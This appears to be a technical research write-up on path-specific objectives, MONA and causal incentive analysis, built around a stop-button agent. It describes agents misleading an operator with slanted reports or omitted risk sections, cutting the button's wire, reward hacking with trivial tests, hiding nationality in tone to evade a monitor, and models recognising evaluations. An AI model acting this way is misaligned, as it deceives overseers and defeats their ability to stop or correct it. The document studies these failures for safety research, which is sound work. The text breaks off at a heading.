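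Each network learns by gradient descent to pick topics its users like. The experiment runs 20 environments side by side, and every ten steps a selection process called population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This favours networks whose users have become predictable, because it is easier to get clicks from predictable users.

To apply the path-specific objective, Farquhar and colleagues calculated each network's selection score as if its users' preferences had followed a baseline, so a network gained nothing by changing them. They tried one baseline of each kind described earlier: random recommendations, slowly strengthening favourites and the users' starting preferences.

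The experiment was run with 100 random seeds, training the networks for 2,000 steps each time. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, with random recommendations doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and calculating the objective added less than 15% to the training time. The paper plots the drift but gives no figure for how much of it the objective prevented.

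The objective slowed one kind of influence on users, but their loyalty changed about as much as it did under ordinary training. The designers intended this, because they considered it acceptable for a recommender to win loyalty through good service and had not classed loyalty as delicate.

The experiment also included context swapping, a remedy from Krueger and colleagues that moves the networks to different environments at every step, so that a network is less likely to benefit from changes it has caused. Swapping reduced drift at first, mainly because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate because they could not overfit to one group of users, which eventually led to more drift. Farquhar and colleagues add that networks return to the same environments every so often, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

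Some drift remained under every method. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it repeatedly shows people their favourite topics. The environment is not stable, meaning that preferences can drift even when no network gains from it, so a designer cannot tell from the drift alone whether the incentive is gone.

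### Two games of deception

Sahbane and colleagues tested their version of the objective in two small games where one player, the signaller, can mislead another. In one, the signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 if there is no attack, and it also earns 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

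Without a safeguard, the signaller always defends, and the other player attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by pretending to be strong, but would earn only 1 by retreating. The path-specific version removes the arrow from the signaller's action to the other player's decision. Defending no longer prevents an attack in the model the signaller trains on, so a weak signaller retreats and earns the 1 for the action that suits it. This honesty lowers the signaller's expected reward from 2.9 to 2.8 per game.

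In the other game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to a player, who must bet on which number the signaller saw. The signaller usually earns something when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can earn more if the player bets on a particular wrong number. All of its reward depends on the bet, so when the designer removes the report's effect on the bet, every report scores the same and the signaller learns nothing.

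Sahbane and colleagues preferred a method called shielding, which produced the best honest policy in both games. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and switches to a better one only if a checker finds no deception in it. The checker uses the definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues. Under this definition, a signaller deceives a person if it intentionally causes the person's decision, the person holds a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief.

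A shield can therefore allow honest advice while blocking lies, but someone has to define deception and check for it. In these experiments, the checker examined every possible situation in single-round games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Checking every situation would be impractical in most real settings. A path-specific objective needs no test for lies, but it removes the reward for informing people as well as for deceiving them.

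This matters less for the stop-button agent, which earns its reward mainly by doing the work. But an agent that only gives advice is in the same position as the signaller in the betting game, so its designer would have to add a reward for accuracy that does not depend on what the listener decides.

### MONA and the incentive it leaves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained language models with a related method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

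score = immediate reward + approval.

The overseer has to give this score before seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

The paper's main theorem uses the same graphical criterion as path-specific objectives. Under ordinary training, an action can affect every later state and reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the score for the current action, so the agent has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval score.

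A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence approval, so it can gain by persuading its overseer that a bad action is good. Suppose the operator reads the report, decides whether to stop the agent, and thereby determines its reward, all within one step. Slanting the report still earns 8 and careful work earns 7.9, so MONA does not discourage slanting here. MONA does remove the reward for a slower scheme, in which the agent reports honestly in the first week to make a slanted report more convincing in the second. A path-specific objective with a suitable baseline removes both incentives, but unlike MONA, it requires an estimate of what the operator would have decided after the default.

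Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where ordinary training teaches an agent to cheat over several steps.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on tests it had not written. The pattern was the same across ten random seeds.

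**Loan applications.** The model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The correct answer matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Since a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

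In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and get twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released with the original experiment. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

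In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they are weak evidence of how learned approval would perform after full training.

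Approval also has to be independent of real outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval score for a summary depended on the decision a second, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries that led this model to use nationality, even though the agent was optimising only one step at a time. The same problem would arise if a stop-button designer based approval on whether a simulated operator let the agent finish.

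### Changing how the human reacts

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with a path-specific objective. MONA comes closest, but it limits how far ahead the agent is rewarded for planning and does not fix a human decision at its default. Hahm and colleagues' causal influence prompting gives an agent a diagram to read but does not change its training objective.

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent as doing things for reasons if it would act differently when its actions influenced the world differently. A suitable test can build on this idea. If an agent slants its report because this makes the operator less likely to stop the agent, it should no longer slant the report once doing so doesn't have that effect.

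In a constructed version of the test, the designer trains agents with two simulated operators. One reacts as before. The other is suspicious of slanted reports and stops the agent after them with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. The second operator responds to the default and to careful work just as the first does.

| Agent's choice | Ordinary reward, original operator | Ordinary reward, suspicious operator | Path-specific score, either operator |
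|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slanted report | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| Careful work, plain report | 7.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

The ordinary agent slants its report to the original operator but works carefully with the suspicious one, where it earns 7.9 instead of 0. The path-specific agent works carefully with both. Because the two agents behave the same way with the suspicious operator, the designer has to compare each agent's behaviour across both simulators.

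The default decision has to stay fixed because a path-specific agent is supposed to respond to changes in it. If the second operator also let the agent continue only 20% of the time after a plain report, the path-specific agent would switch to ordinary work, as it did with the "no report" baseline. That switch would not mean it was trying to influence her.

An agent that has learned nothing might also behave the same way with both operators. To rule this out, the designer can change something that should affect the agent's choice. If the penalty for careful work rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the path-specific score for careful work falls to 4.5, and a properly trained agent should switch to ordinary work with a plain report.

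Random variation in training can also hide the result. With the original operator, slanting earns only 0.1 more than careful work, so some ordinary agents might settle on careful work by chance. The designer could train many agents with different seeds, or make slanting more persuasive. Slanting would earn 9 if it prevented every stop.

The test should also vary how the operator reacts to careful work. Suppose an agent has learned a simple rule against slanting but otherwise chooses whatever makes the operator most likely to let it finish with a good reward. It works carefully with both operators above and passes the test. Now suppose the suspicious operator also stops the agent 90% of the time after careful work, perhaps because she distrusts unfamiliar methods. The actual expected reward for careful work is then 0.1 × 12 − 0.5 = 0.7. The rule-following agent switches to ordinary work, which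 earns 5, while a path-specific agent keeps working carefully and earns less, as with the database migration.

### Testing the procedure and testing the network

The designer has to retrain the agents with each operator. Carey, Fox and Everitt distinguish changes that agents know about when they settle on a policy from changes made afterwards without their knowledge. If the designer makes the operator suspicious only after training, an ordinary agent that can't notice the change will keep slanting, so the designer can't infer its reasons from its unchanged behaviour.

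Retraining tests what the training procedure encourages, but a company deploys one particular network. To test that network, the designer can give it different descriptions of the operator. The designer might tell the agent in one test that she checks the logs whenever a report looks too good, and in another that she relies on the agent's summary. Both descriptions should include the same reaction to a plain report. If the agent slants its report only when told that she relies on the summary, its choice depends on how it expects her to react.

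*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a similar comparison in a benchmark for language-model agents. Each of its seven computer tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a job from an account with extra privileges. The agent may use the shortcut in two of the benchmark's eight variants, but the shortcut helps in only one of those two. Comparing them shows whether the shortcut's usefulness affects the agent's choice when permission stays the same.

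Across all variants, ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. A designer could adapt the benchmark to human decisions by varying whether a misleading message would change an approver's mind.

### What the network may have learned instead

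Some evidence suggests that networks learn what their objective rewards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on different rewards in the same setting. Networks rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an optimal long-term planner, while those rewarded for each step separately behaved most like a strategy that looks one step ahead. As the researchers extended credit further into the future, the trained networks' behaviour shifted towards long-term planning.

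But agents with different motives can behave the same way during training and differently afterwards. Carey, Fox and Everitt give the example of an agent trained to reach a coin in a video game. If the coin is always in the same place during training, the agent may learn to go to that place, and then fail when the coin is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Correct rewards do not prevent it, because going to the coin and going to its usual place earn the same reward during training.

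A path-specific agent could make a similar mistake. If it can influence the operator only through written reports during training, it might learn to avoid slanted wording without becoming indifferent to her decision. It could then pass every version of the changed-reaction test that uses the same reports. If the company later gives the agent access to her calendar, its training doesn't guarantee that it won't schedule her review for the end of a long shift.

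The agent may also know how to influence the operator even if it has no reason to. Carey, Fox and Everitt describe a theorem that an agent able to adapt optimally to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. A capable agent may therefore understand how slanted reports affect the operator. If the company later trains it further on ordinary reward, such as customer ratings, it could gain a reason to use that knowledge. The designer should repeat the test after any further training.

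Language models also start with habits from earlier training. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned a higher reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left it out and hinted at it through tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. That habit happened to match what the designers wanted, but a model could equally start with a habit of manipulating people.

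*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in conversations, provides some evidence of this. When researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer users towards a particular outcome, the model shifted towards emotional tactics that weaken users' resistance. The paper also warns of a tendency to manipulate without being told to. A path-specific objective stops rewarding this behaviour, but training may do little to remove it if it doesn't lower the agent's reward. In the running example, slanting lowers the reward by 1 whether or not it works, so training does discourage it.

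Behaviour may also fail to reveal what a network represents internally. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models choose between two actions in strategic games. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the network's internal activity strongly encoded the incentive to prefer one action, but its choices only weakly reflected that incentive. A model like this could pass a behavioural test while representing what it stands to gain from the operator's decision. Finding such a representation would give the designer a reason to test more situations, though it would not prove that the model would act on it.

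The model may also recognise the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can reason about whether someone is evaluating them, and that some behave differently when they think someone is. They tried to reduce this effect by using ordinary office tasks with low stakes. Two briefings that differ only in how easily the operator is fooled could look suspicious to such a model, so the designer would do better to let it learn the operator's habits from old messages and logs.

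## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

An agent whose choice does not depend on how the operator reacts passes the changed-reaction test, but it can still mislead her. Suppose the stop-button agent has a fourth option. Its reports normally include a section on what could go wrong. The agent can drop this section and use the time saved on the work, which is then worth 13 if the agent continues. Dropping the section carries no penalty. Without it, the operator sees little reason to worry, so she presses the button only when N is 1, and then only half the time. The chance of a stop is therefore 0.05.

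| Agent's choice | Real chance of a stop | Real expected reward | Path-specific score, plain report as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slanted report | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Careful work, plain report | 0.3 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| No risk section, more work | 0.05 | 0.95 × 13 = 12.35 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 |

The path-specific agent drops the risk section. Its score is calculated as if the operator stops it half the time whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by reassuring her, and the extra points come entirely from the better work. The omission still misleads her. On nine days in twenty, she lets the agent continue when she would have stopped it after a plain report on ordinary work.

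A different baseline would not help. If q is the assumed probability that she lets the agent continue, dropping the section scores 13q, ordinary work with a plain report scores 10q, and careful work scores 12q − 0.5. Dropping the section scores highest for every q above 0. At q = 0, it ties with the plain report at 0.

### Means and side effects

Carey's test of intent implies that the ordinary agent slants its report in order to influence the operator. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a similar test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under that test, roughly, an agent intends an influence if it would be content with some other policy once that influence was guaranteed anyway.

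Dropping the risk section, by contrast, influences the operator only as a side effect. Suppose she will let an ordinary reward maximiser continue 95% of the time whatever it does. Dropping the section then earns 12.35, careful work 10.9 and a plain report 9.5, so the agent still drops it.

By this test, even the ordinary agent doesn't drop the section in order to mislead anyone. But it does have an instrumental control incentive, since its expected reward would fall from 12.35 to 6.5 if the operator decided as she would after a plain report. The two agents act differently when the time saved is worth less. Suppose the work is worth r instead of 13 when the agent drops the section. The ordinary agent drops it if 0.95r is more than the 8 it could get by slanting, so r must be above about 8.4. It would do so even if the work got worse, since at r = 9 its expected reward is 8.55. The path-specific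 agent drops the section only if 0.5r is more than 5.5, so r must be above 11. The path-specific objective therefore prevents omissions that benefit the agent mainly by reassuring the operator, but allows those that would be worthwhile without that effect.

A designer who knows about the risk section can penalize the agent for leaving it out. With the path-specific objective, any penalty above 1 is enough, however strongly the omission reassures the operator. The ordinary agent would need a penalty above 4.35, and it would then go back to slanting. Penalties are therefore easier to set once the incentive is gone, but the designer still has to anticipate the omission, and an agent with many ways to save time may find one that nobody listed. The omissions that save time may also tend to be misleading, because the hardest risks to explain may take the longest to write up.

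### When one variable stands in for another

In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman describe a more worrying case, where the agent behaves just as if it were manipulating someone on purpose. They were criticising a proposal by Carey and colleagues to reward a recommender for the clicks it would get if its users' opinions had not changed.

One example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and is designed to get them to spend money. The game can match a beginner with a much better player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, thinks the weapon decided the match and buys it. To remove the incentive to do this, the designer scores each match by what the beginner would have spent if their ranking of the weapons had stayed the same and everything else had happened as it did.

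This works if the agent is choosing between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier sword that is no better but costs more. Either match teaches the beginner that swords are useful, but only the one with the flashy sword changes how the beginner ranks the two swords. With the original ranking restored, the beginner considers them equally good and buys the cheaper one, so the agent expects no extra money from showing off the flashy one.

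Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a mace. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but it handles differently, and a beginner who watches an expert use it starts to learn how to wield it. The choice of opponent now changes both the ranking and the beginner's knowledge.

| Opponent's weapon | What the beginner learns to use | Beginner's ranking | What the beginner buys |
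|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace first | Mace |
| Mace, as the objective scores it | Mace | Original | Unknown, because this never happens |

The agent has to infer the last row from the other two, and two explanations fit every match it has seen. If beginners buy the weapon they rank highest, the answer is the longsword and the safeguard works. If they buy the weapon they have learned to use, the answer is the mace. An agent that has settled on the second explanation will promote the mace just as it would have without the safeguard.

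Armstrong and Gorman expect this to happen in general when the two variables share information. Manipulative matches change what the beginner knows, and a system that learns from data will associate those changes with high spending. They accept that the substitution may weaken this association and could remove it in some games. More data might eventually include a few beginners who learned the mace and kept their old ranking, but they would be unusual, like Armstrong and Gorman's example of an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

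The example combines two problems that need different remedies. The first is estimation. If knowing how to use a mace has no effect of its own on spending, the agent has learned the wrong model, and an experiment could show this by teaching some beginners to use a mace without changing their ranking. The second is the choice of what to protect. If people do buy what they know how to use, the correct model also recommends the mace, and more data wouldn't change that, because the designer treated the ranking as delicate but not the knowledge.

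The second problem can also arise with the stop button. Suppose the designer adds a reward for clear writing, as rated by the people who read the agent's reports. Readers find reassuring reports clearer, so slanted reports get 2 extra points and others get none. Leaving the fourth option aside, slanting now scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 + 2 = 6, against 5.5 for careful work. The agent slants its reports again, even though its score is still calculated as if slanting could not change the operator's decision.

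### Replies and a change of name

Carey and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the paper itself, warning that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

Everitt, who co-wrote that paper, replied in the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*. He agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially if the variable is statistically related to the reward. He wrote that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals. To make this clearer, he and his co-authors had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" in the 2021 version of their work, *Agent Incentives*. Gorman liked the new name, but Armstrong thought the problem was worse than side effects, because an agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating that specific variable.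 Everitt granted that there might be subtleties there.

Koen Holtman, who had published a similar design under the title *Counterfactual Planning*, defended the method within limits. He pointed out that if every post available to a recommender changes its users' opinions, their opinions will change whichever posts it shows. But removing the incentive can still prevent the recommender from deliberately working to change them. In his example, a user clicks on a suggested cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4. Anyone who clicks on one panda post becomes a convert and clicks on all the later ones. Over five suggestions, panda posts would get 2 clicks on average and cat posts about 0.97. An agent that calculates as if the user's opinion of pandas stays the same predicts only 0.66 clicks from panda posts, so it shows cats.

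Holtman also thought the game example left it unclear whether the designer objects to the changed ranking or to the attempt to make beginners spend as much as possible. If knowledge carries the same influence as the ranking, the designer can assume a default value for knowledge too, which would also reduce the problem of improbable combinations. But each variable added this way leaves the agent less able to raise spending. He noted that a designer who keeps adding variables might as well choose opponents at random. He prefers to say that such methods "suppress" an incentive, because "remove" overstates what they do.

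There was also originally no term for influence in general, whether or not the agent benefits from it. Carey defines one, the impact incentive, in a thesis chapter written with Everitt and three others. The term covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable, either as a means or as a side effect. In the running example, the path-specific agent has no instrumental control incentive on the operator's decision, but it still has an impact on that decision, because its best choice cuts her chance of pressing the button from 0.5 to 0.05.

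The thesis gives graphical criteria for ruling out both impact and instrumental incentives when the agent makes a single decision. Cutting the arrow A → H in the objective rules out only instrumental incentives. To exclude every influence on the operator, a designer would have to show that the agent's action cannot reach her, which is impossible if the agent sends her reports.

### Stability as an assumption

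Farquhar and colleagues also rely on the state being stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Path-specific objectives suit states that are easy to harm deliberately but rarely harmed otherwise. They draw a parallel with computer security, where making people type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

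Farquhar and colleagues reinterpret earlier proposals, such as decoupled approval and frozen preference models, as path-specific objectives. These proposals need the same condition, a need that the researchers say nobody had acknowledged before.

One example is enough to show that a state is not stable. In this report, the fourth option shows this for the operator, and the drift under random recommendations showed it for the simulated users. Proving stability is much harder. If deliberate action can harm a state, then some sequence of actions does the harm, and an agent might carry out that sequence for unrelated reasons. No manipulable state is therefore stable against every possible behaviour. A claim of stability has to mean that harmful sequences are rare among the things an agent is likely to do, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree.

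Modelling a capable agent as acting at random also understates how often it will mislead people. Such an agent searches for the action with the highest score, and if high-scoring actions tend to be misleading, it will choose misleading ones far more often than a random agent would. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender whose only objective is to show interesting content would radicalise this user as reliably as one designed to do so.

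They consider stability more plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. Political opinions might belong to the second group, since most people manage to think for themselves even though many others try to influence them. An operator who has spent years dealing with optimistic contractors might also belong to it.

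An operator who has learned to distrust optimistic contractors knows how people write when they are hiding something. That experience may not help her with an AI agent, because a fluent report that lacks a risk section may show none of the usual signs.

A designer can test stability for a particular agent by planting faults in a set of tasks, then giving some operators the trained agent's own reports and others the default reports on the same tasks. A difference as large as the one in the running example, between stopping 5% and 50% of tasks, would be obvious after a few dozen reviews. But even if operators caught the fault in all of 300 independent reviews, they could still be missing about 1% of faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would add up to many missed faults for an agent that files thousands of reports a month. The figure would also apply only to similar faults, similar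 operators and the version of the agent tested.

### Penalising any change in the human

A designer who doubts that the operator's judgement is stable could penalise the agent for changing it at all. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their approach with such methods, which aim to stop the agent from changing part of the environment for any reason. One of these, from Carroll and colleagues, estimates how much a recommender shifts its users' preferences and penalises the shift.

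In the stop button example, the designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's path-specific score. The penalty is λ times the difference between the actual probability of a stop and 0.5, its probability under the default.

| Agent's choice | Change in the chance of a stop | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slanted report | 0.4 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
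| Careful work, plain report | 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| No risk section, more work | 0.45 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.15 | 4.7 |

The penalty stops the agent from dropping the risk section only once λ exceeds about 3.3. Careful work already scores lower than ordinary work once λ exceeds 2.5, so no value of λ makes the agent choose careful work. The operator rightly stops a careful agent less often because its work is better, but the penalty is the same as if the agent had changed her decisions by hiding the risks.

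The penalty also brings back the incentive that the path-specific objective removed. It depends on the operator's real decision, so the diagram again contains a path from the agent's action through H to something the agent is scored on. The agent now gains by keeping the operator's chance of pressing the button at exactly 0.5. Suppose it can add a vague warning to any report, which lowers its score by 0.1, and can word the warning so that she presses the button half the time. Careful work with a needless warning then scores 5.4 at every λ. Dropping the risk section and adding the warning scores 6.4, the highest score available at λ = 4. The operator presses the button as often as she would have after a plain report, but the agent has deliberately frightened her, and she no longer knows what the risks are.

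A penalty for influencing the operator can do further harm if it compares her with how she was before the task, rather than with how she would have been if the agent had followed the default. If a colleague tells her about a fault that the agent had nothing to do with, she becomes more likely to press the button. The agent would then have a reason to play the fault down, to keep her as she was. Under Farquhar and colleagues' objective, the agent tries neither to keep the human's state constant nor to avoid influencing it.

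The designer can still measure how much the agent changes the operator's decisions, as long as the measurement isn't part of the agent's score. If a test with planted faults shows that operators miss more of them when the risk section is absent, the designer can require the section or penalise the agent for omitting it, and the agent gains nothing by managing the operator's reactions. Training many agents and deploying the one that changes her decisions least would select agents by that measurement, and would favour those that have learned to add the vague warning.

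## How the guarantee relates to statements of human ability in ATL

Suppose a designer trains the stop-button agent on a path-specific objective and also verifies that ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped is true. The agent may still change the operator's decision by leaving out the risk section. The objective ensures that the agent gains nothing from this change, and the truth of the formula means that the operator can still press the button.

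| | Ability property in ATL | No incentive under a path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifies over | Some strategy for the human, against every strategy for the AI | Every policy for the AI and every alternative action |
| Model of how the human responds | None | One fixed response function |
| Utility | None | The agent's, averaged over the noise |
| Evidence | The moves available in each state and where they lead | The causal diagram with arrows cut, then tests of the trained agent |

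The ATL formula is true if the operator has at least one strategy that works. In the causal statement she has a single response function, and it does not matter what else she could do. Once the designer has cut the arrows into H, no policy can change H, so the causal statement holds whether the agent's policy is good or bad.

The ability property covers everything the AI could do, so it holds even if the agent is badly trained or an attacker has taken it over. But the causal guarantee applies to the agent's behaviour only if the agent actually maximises the path-specific objective.

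The ATL property and the causal guarantee also require different evidence. A program can check the ATL formula by searching the game structure, and an engineer can check the game structure by trying the button in every state. If pressing the button fails in any state, the property is false. A misleading report does not by itself refute the causal guarantee, because the agent may have written it for reasons unrelated to the operator's decision. To test the guarantee, the designer has to compare agents trained with different simulated operators, which gives a statistical result.

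### From a causal model to a game

To compare the guarantees directly, a designer needs one model that contains both the human's options and her response function. Kerkhove and colleagues provide a way to build one. They fix the noise, so that every variable in the causal model has a definite value, and then choose which variables belong to players. Each player controls one variable, and its possible values are the player's moves.

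The causal order determines who moves when. A variable that depends only on outside factors is at level one, a variable that also depends on level-one variables is at level two, and so on. Players with the lowest-level variables have rank 1 and move first, players at the next level have rank 2, and players of equal rank move at the same time. In the example of the car with a driving assistant, the driver and the sensor both have rank 1 because each depends only on the obstacle and the driver's attention. The assistant has rank 2 because it reacts to them. The game has one starting state, four states after the driver and the sensor have moved, and eight final states after the assistant has moved.

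Each move is an intervention that sets the player's variable to the chosen value. Variables without a player, such as whether there is a collision, keep their functions throughout.

Every state records a value for every variable. For players who have yet to move, this is the value that the causal model predicts after the moves so far. With an obstacle and a distracted driver, "no collision" is therefore already true at the start. F also counts the present moment, so on a day when the model predicts a stop, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped would be true from the start, even if the agent could cut the wire to the button. The formula has its intended meaning only if "stopped" counts in final states alone. The results that Kerkhove and colleagues prove about strategies also concern final states.

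The causal strategy profile is the set of strategies that reproduce the causal model. Each player looks at the moves so far and chooses the value its own function would give. In the car example, the driver keeps driving, the sensor signals the obstacle, and the assistant brakes.

Their Lemma 4.3 covers the case where the players in a group X make fixed moves x while everyone else follows this profile. Every variable in the final state then has the value it would have in the causal model under do(X = x), with the same noise. In the car example, a silent sensor therefore leads to the same collision as an intervention that silences it.

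A but-for cause of an outcome is a choice without which the outcome would not have happened. According to Corollary 4.7, a player's choice is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the player had a strategy to prevent that outcome, provided that everyone else follows the causal profile.

The corollary is safe to use for a single player. Kerkhove and colleagues also state it for groups, but their definition of a cause excludes any group that contains a smaller group sufficient by itself, and they do not check this condition in the printed proof. In the car example, the sensor and the assistant together had a strategy to prevent the safe outcome by causing a collision. But the assistant could have caused one alone by not braking, so the pair is not a but-for cause of the safe outcome.

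In the stop-button example, the agent has rank 1 and the operator has rank 2. Suppose N, which measures how easy-going the operator is, equals 3. She then stops the agent after a plain report but lets it continue after a slanted one. If the agent slants its report and finishes, the slant is a but-for cause of its finishing, because she would have stopped it after a plain report. Her decision not to press the button is also a but-for cause, because pressing it would have stopped the agent.

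The corollary is weaker than an ATL statement because it assumes that everyone else follows the causal profile. If the operator can secure a stop whatever the AI does, she can also secure one when the AI acts as predicted, so her decision is a but-for cause whenever the agent finishes. But her decision can also be a but-for cause when the ATL formula is false, as when the agent could have cut the wire but only slanted its report.

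### The path-specific score as a play of the game

A lemma by Kerkhove and colleagues implies a link to path-specific objectives. They do not discuss these objectives, so the derivation is this reference's own. The link holds for one setting of the noise at a time, and its derivation has three steps.

1. Let the AI play the default action ā while everyone else follows the causal profile. By the lemma, the final state matches do(A = ā), so it contains the move that the human would have made after the default. Call this move h̄.
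2. Let the AI play the action a and let the human play h̄, while everyone else follows the profile. By the lemma, now applied to the AI and the human together, the final state matches do(A = a, H = h̄).
3. The agent's utility in that state is U_{a, h̄}. This is the path-specific score of a for that noise setting, in the form that Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives it.

Averaging over the noise gives the expected score. If the agent acts several times, its later moves follow the policy that the objective assumes, and every human decision classed as delicate takes its default value. The lemma applies only to variables that belong to players, so protecting the operator's beliefs as well as her decision requires an extra player who controls those beliefs.

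The game for the running example has ten states: the start, three states after the AI's move and six final states. The table shows the rewards when N is 3, with the plain report on ordinary work as the default.

| AI's move | Operator's predicted move | Reward with that move | Reward if she stops the agent, as after the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Slanted report | Continue | 9 | −1 |
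| Careful work, plain report | Stop | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The path-specific score is in the last column. An ordinary agent that knew N was 3 would slant its report, while a path-specific agent would do ordinary work and report plainly. If N were 7, the operator would let the agent continue after every report, and both columns would contain 10, 9 and 11.5. Averaged over all ten values of N, the path-specific scores are 5, 4 and 5.5, the same as before.

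The path-specific objective uses only three of the six final states, one for each AI move, and the operator makes the same move in all three. In the row for the slanted report, she could make this move but would not. The ATL formula allows her any move, so all six final states matter. The formula is true if, after each AI move, she has at least one move that leads to "stopped". Changing N changes which final states the objective uses, but in this example it does not change the set of final states, so the answer to the ATL question is the same every day.

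### Four combinations

The operator's power to stop the agent and the agent's incentive to influence her can exist together or separately.

| Situation | She can secure a stop | The agent has an incentive to influence her decision | The agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working button, path-specific objective | Yes | No | Careful work, 5.5 |
| Working button, ordinary reward | Yes | Yes | Slanted report, 8 |
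| Disconnected button, ordinary reward | No | No | Careful work, 11.5 |
| Wire that the agent can cut, ordinary reward | No | Yes | Slanted report, 8 |

The two situations with a working button have the same moves and outcomes. They differ only in how the designer scores the agent, so the ability formula must have the same truth value in both.

With a disconnected button, a designer who tested only for manipulation would find none and might conclude that the operator was in control.

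In the last situation, the agent can do ordinary work, report plainly and cut the wire. Cutting the wire reduces its reward by 3, but the agent then always finishes and earns 7. Since slanting the report earns 8, an ordinary agent leaves the wire alone and misleads the operator. The ability formula is still false, because it covers every move the agent could make, including those it has no reason to make.

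If the designer switches to the path-specific objective, the agent cuts the wire. This objective scores each action as if the operator decided as she would after a plain report, but her decision doesn't matter once the wire is cut. Cutting it therefore still scores 7, while careful work scores 5.5. Under ordinary reward, slanting (8) and careful work (7.9) both score higher than cutting the wire, but only because they make the operator less likely to stop the agent, an effect the new objective doesn't credit. The ability formula would have shown the designer the risk from the wire, but not that changing the objective would make the agent cut it.

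In Kerkhove and colleagues' construction, a player can always choose any value of its variable on its turn, whatever has happened before. The AI therefore cannot take away the operator's option to press the button, so the model can represent the cut wire only by letting her press it without effect. This requires separate variables for "pressed" and "stopped", as in a careful causal diagram.

### Whether a logic can express the causal property

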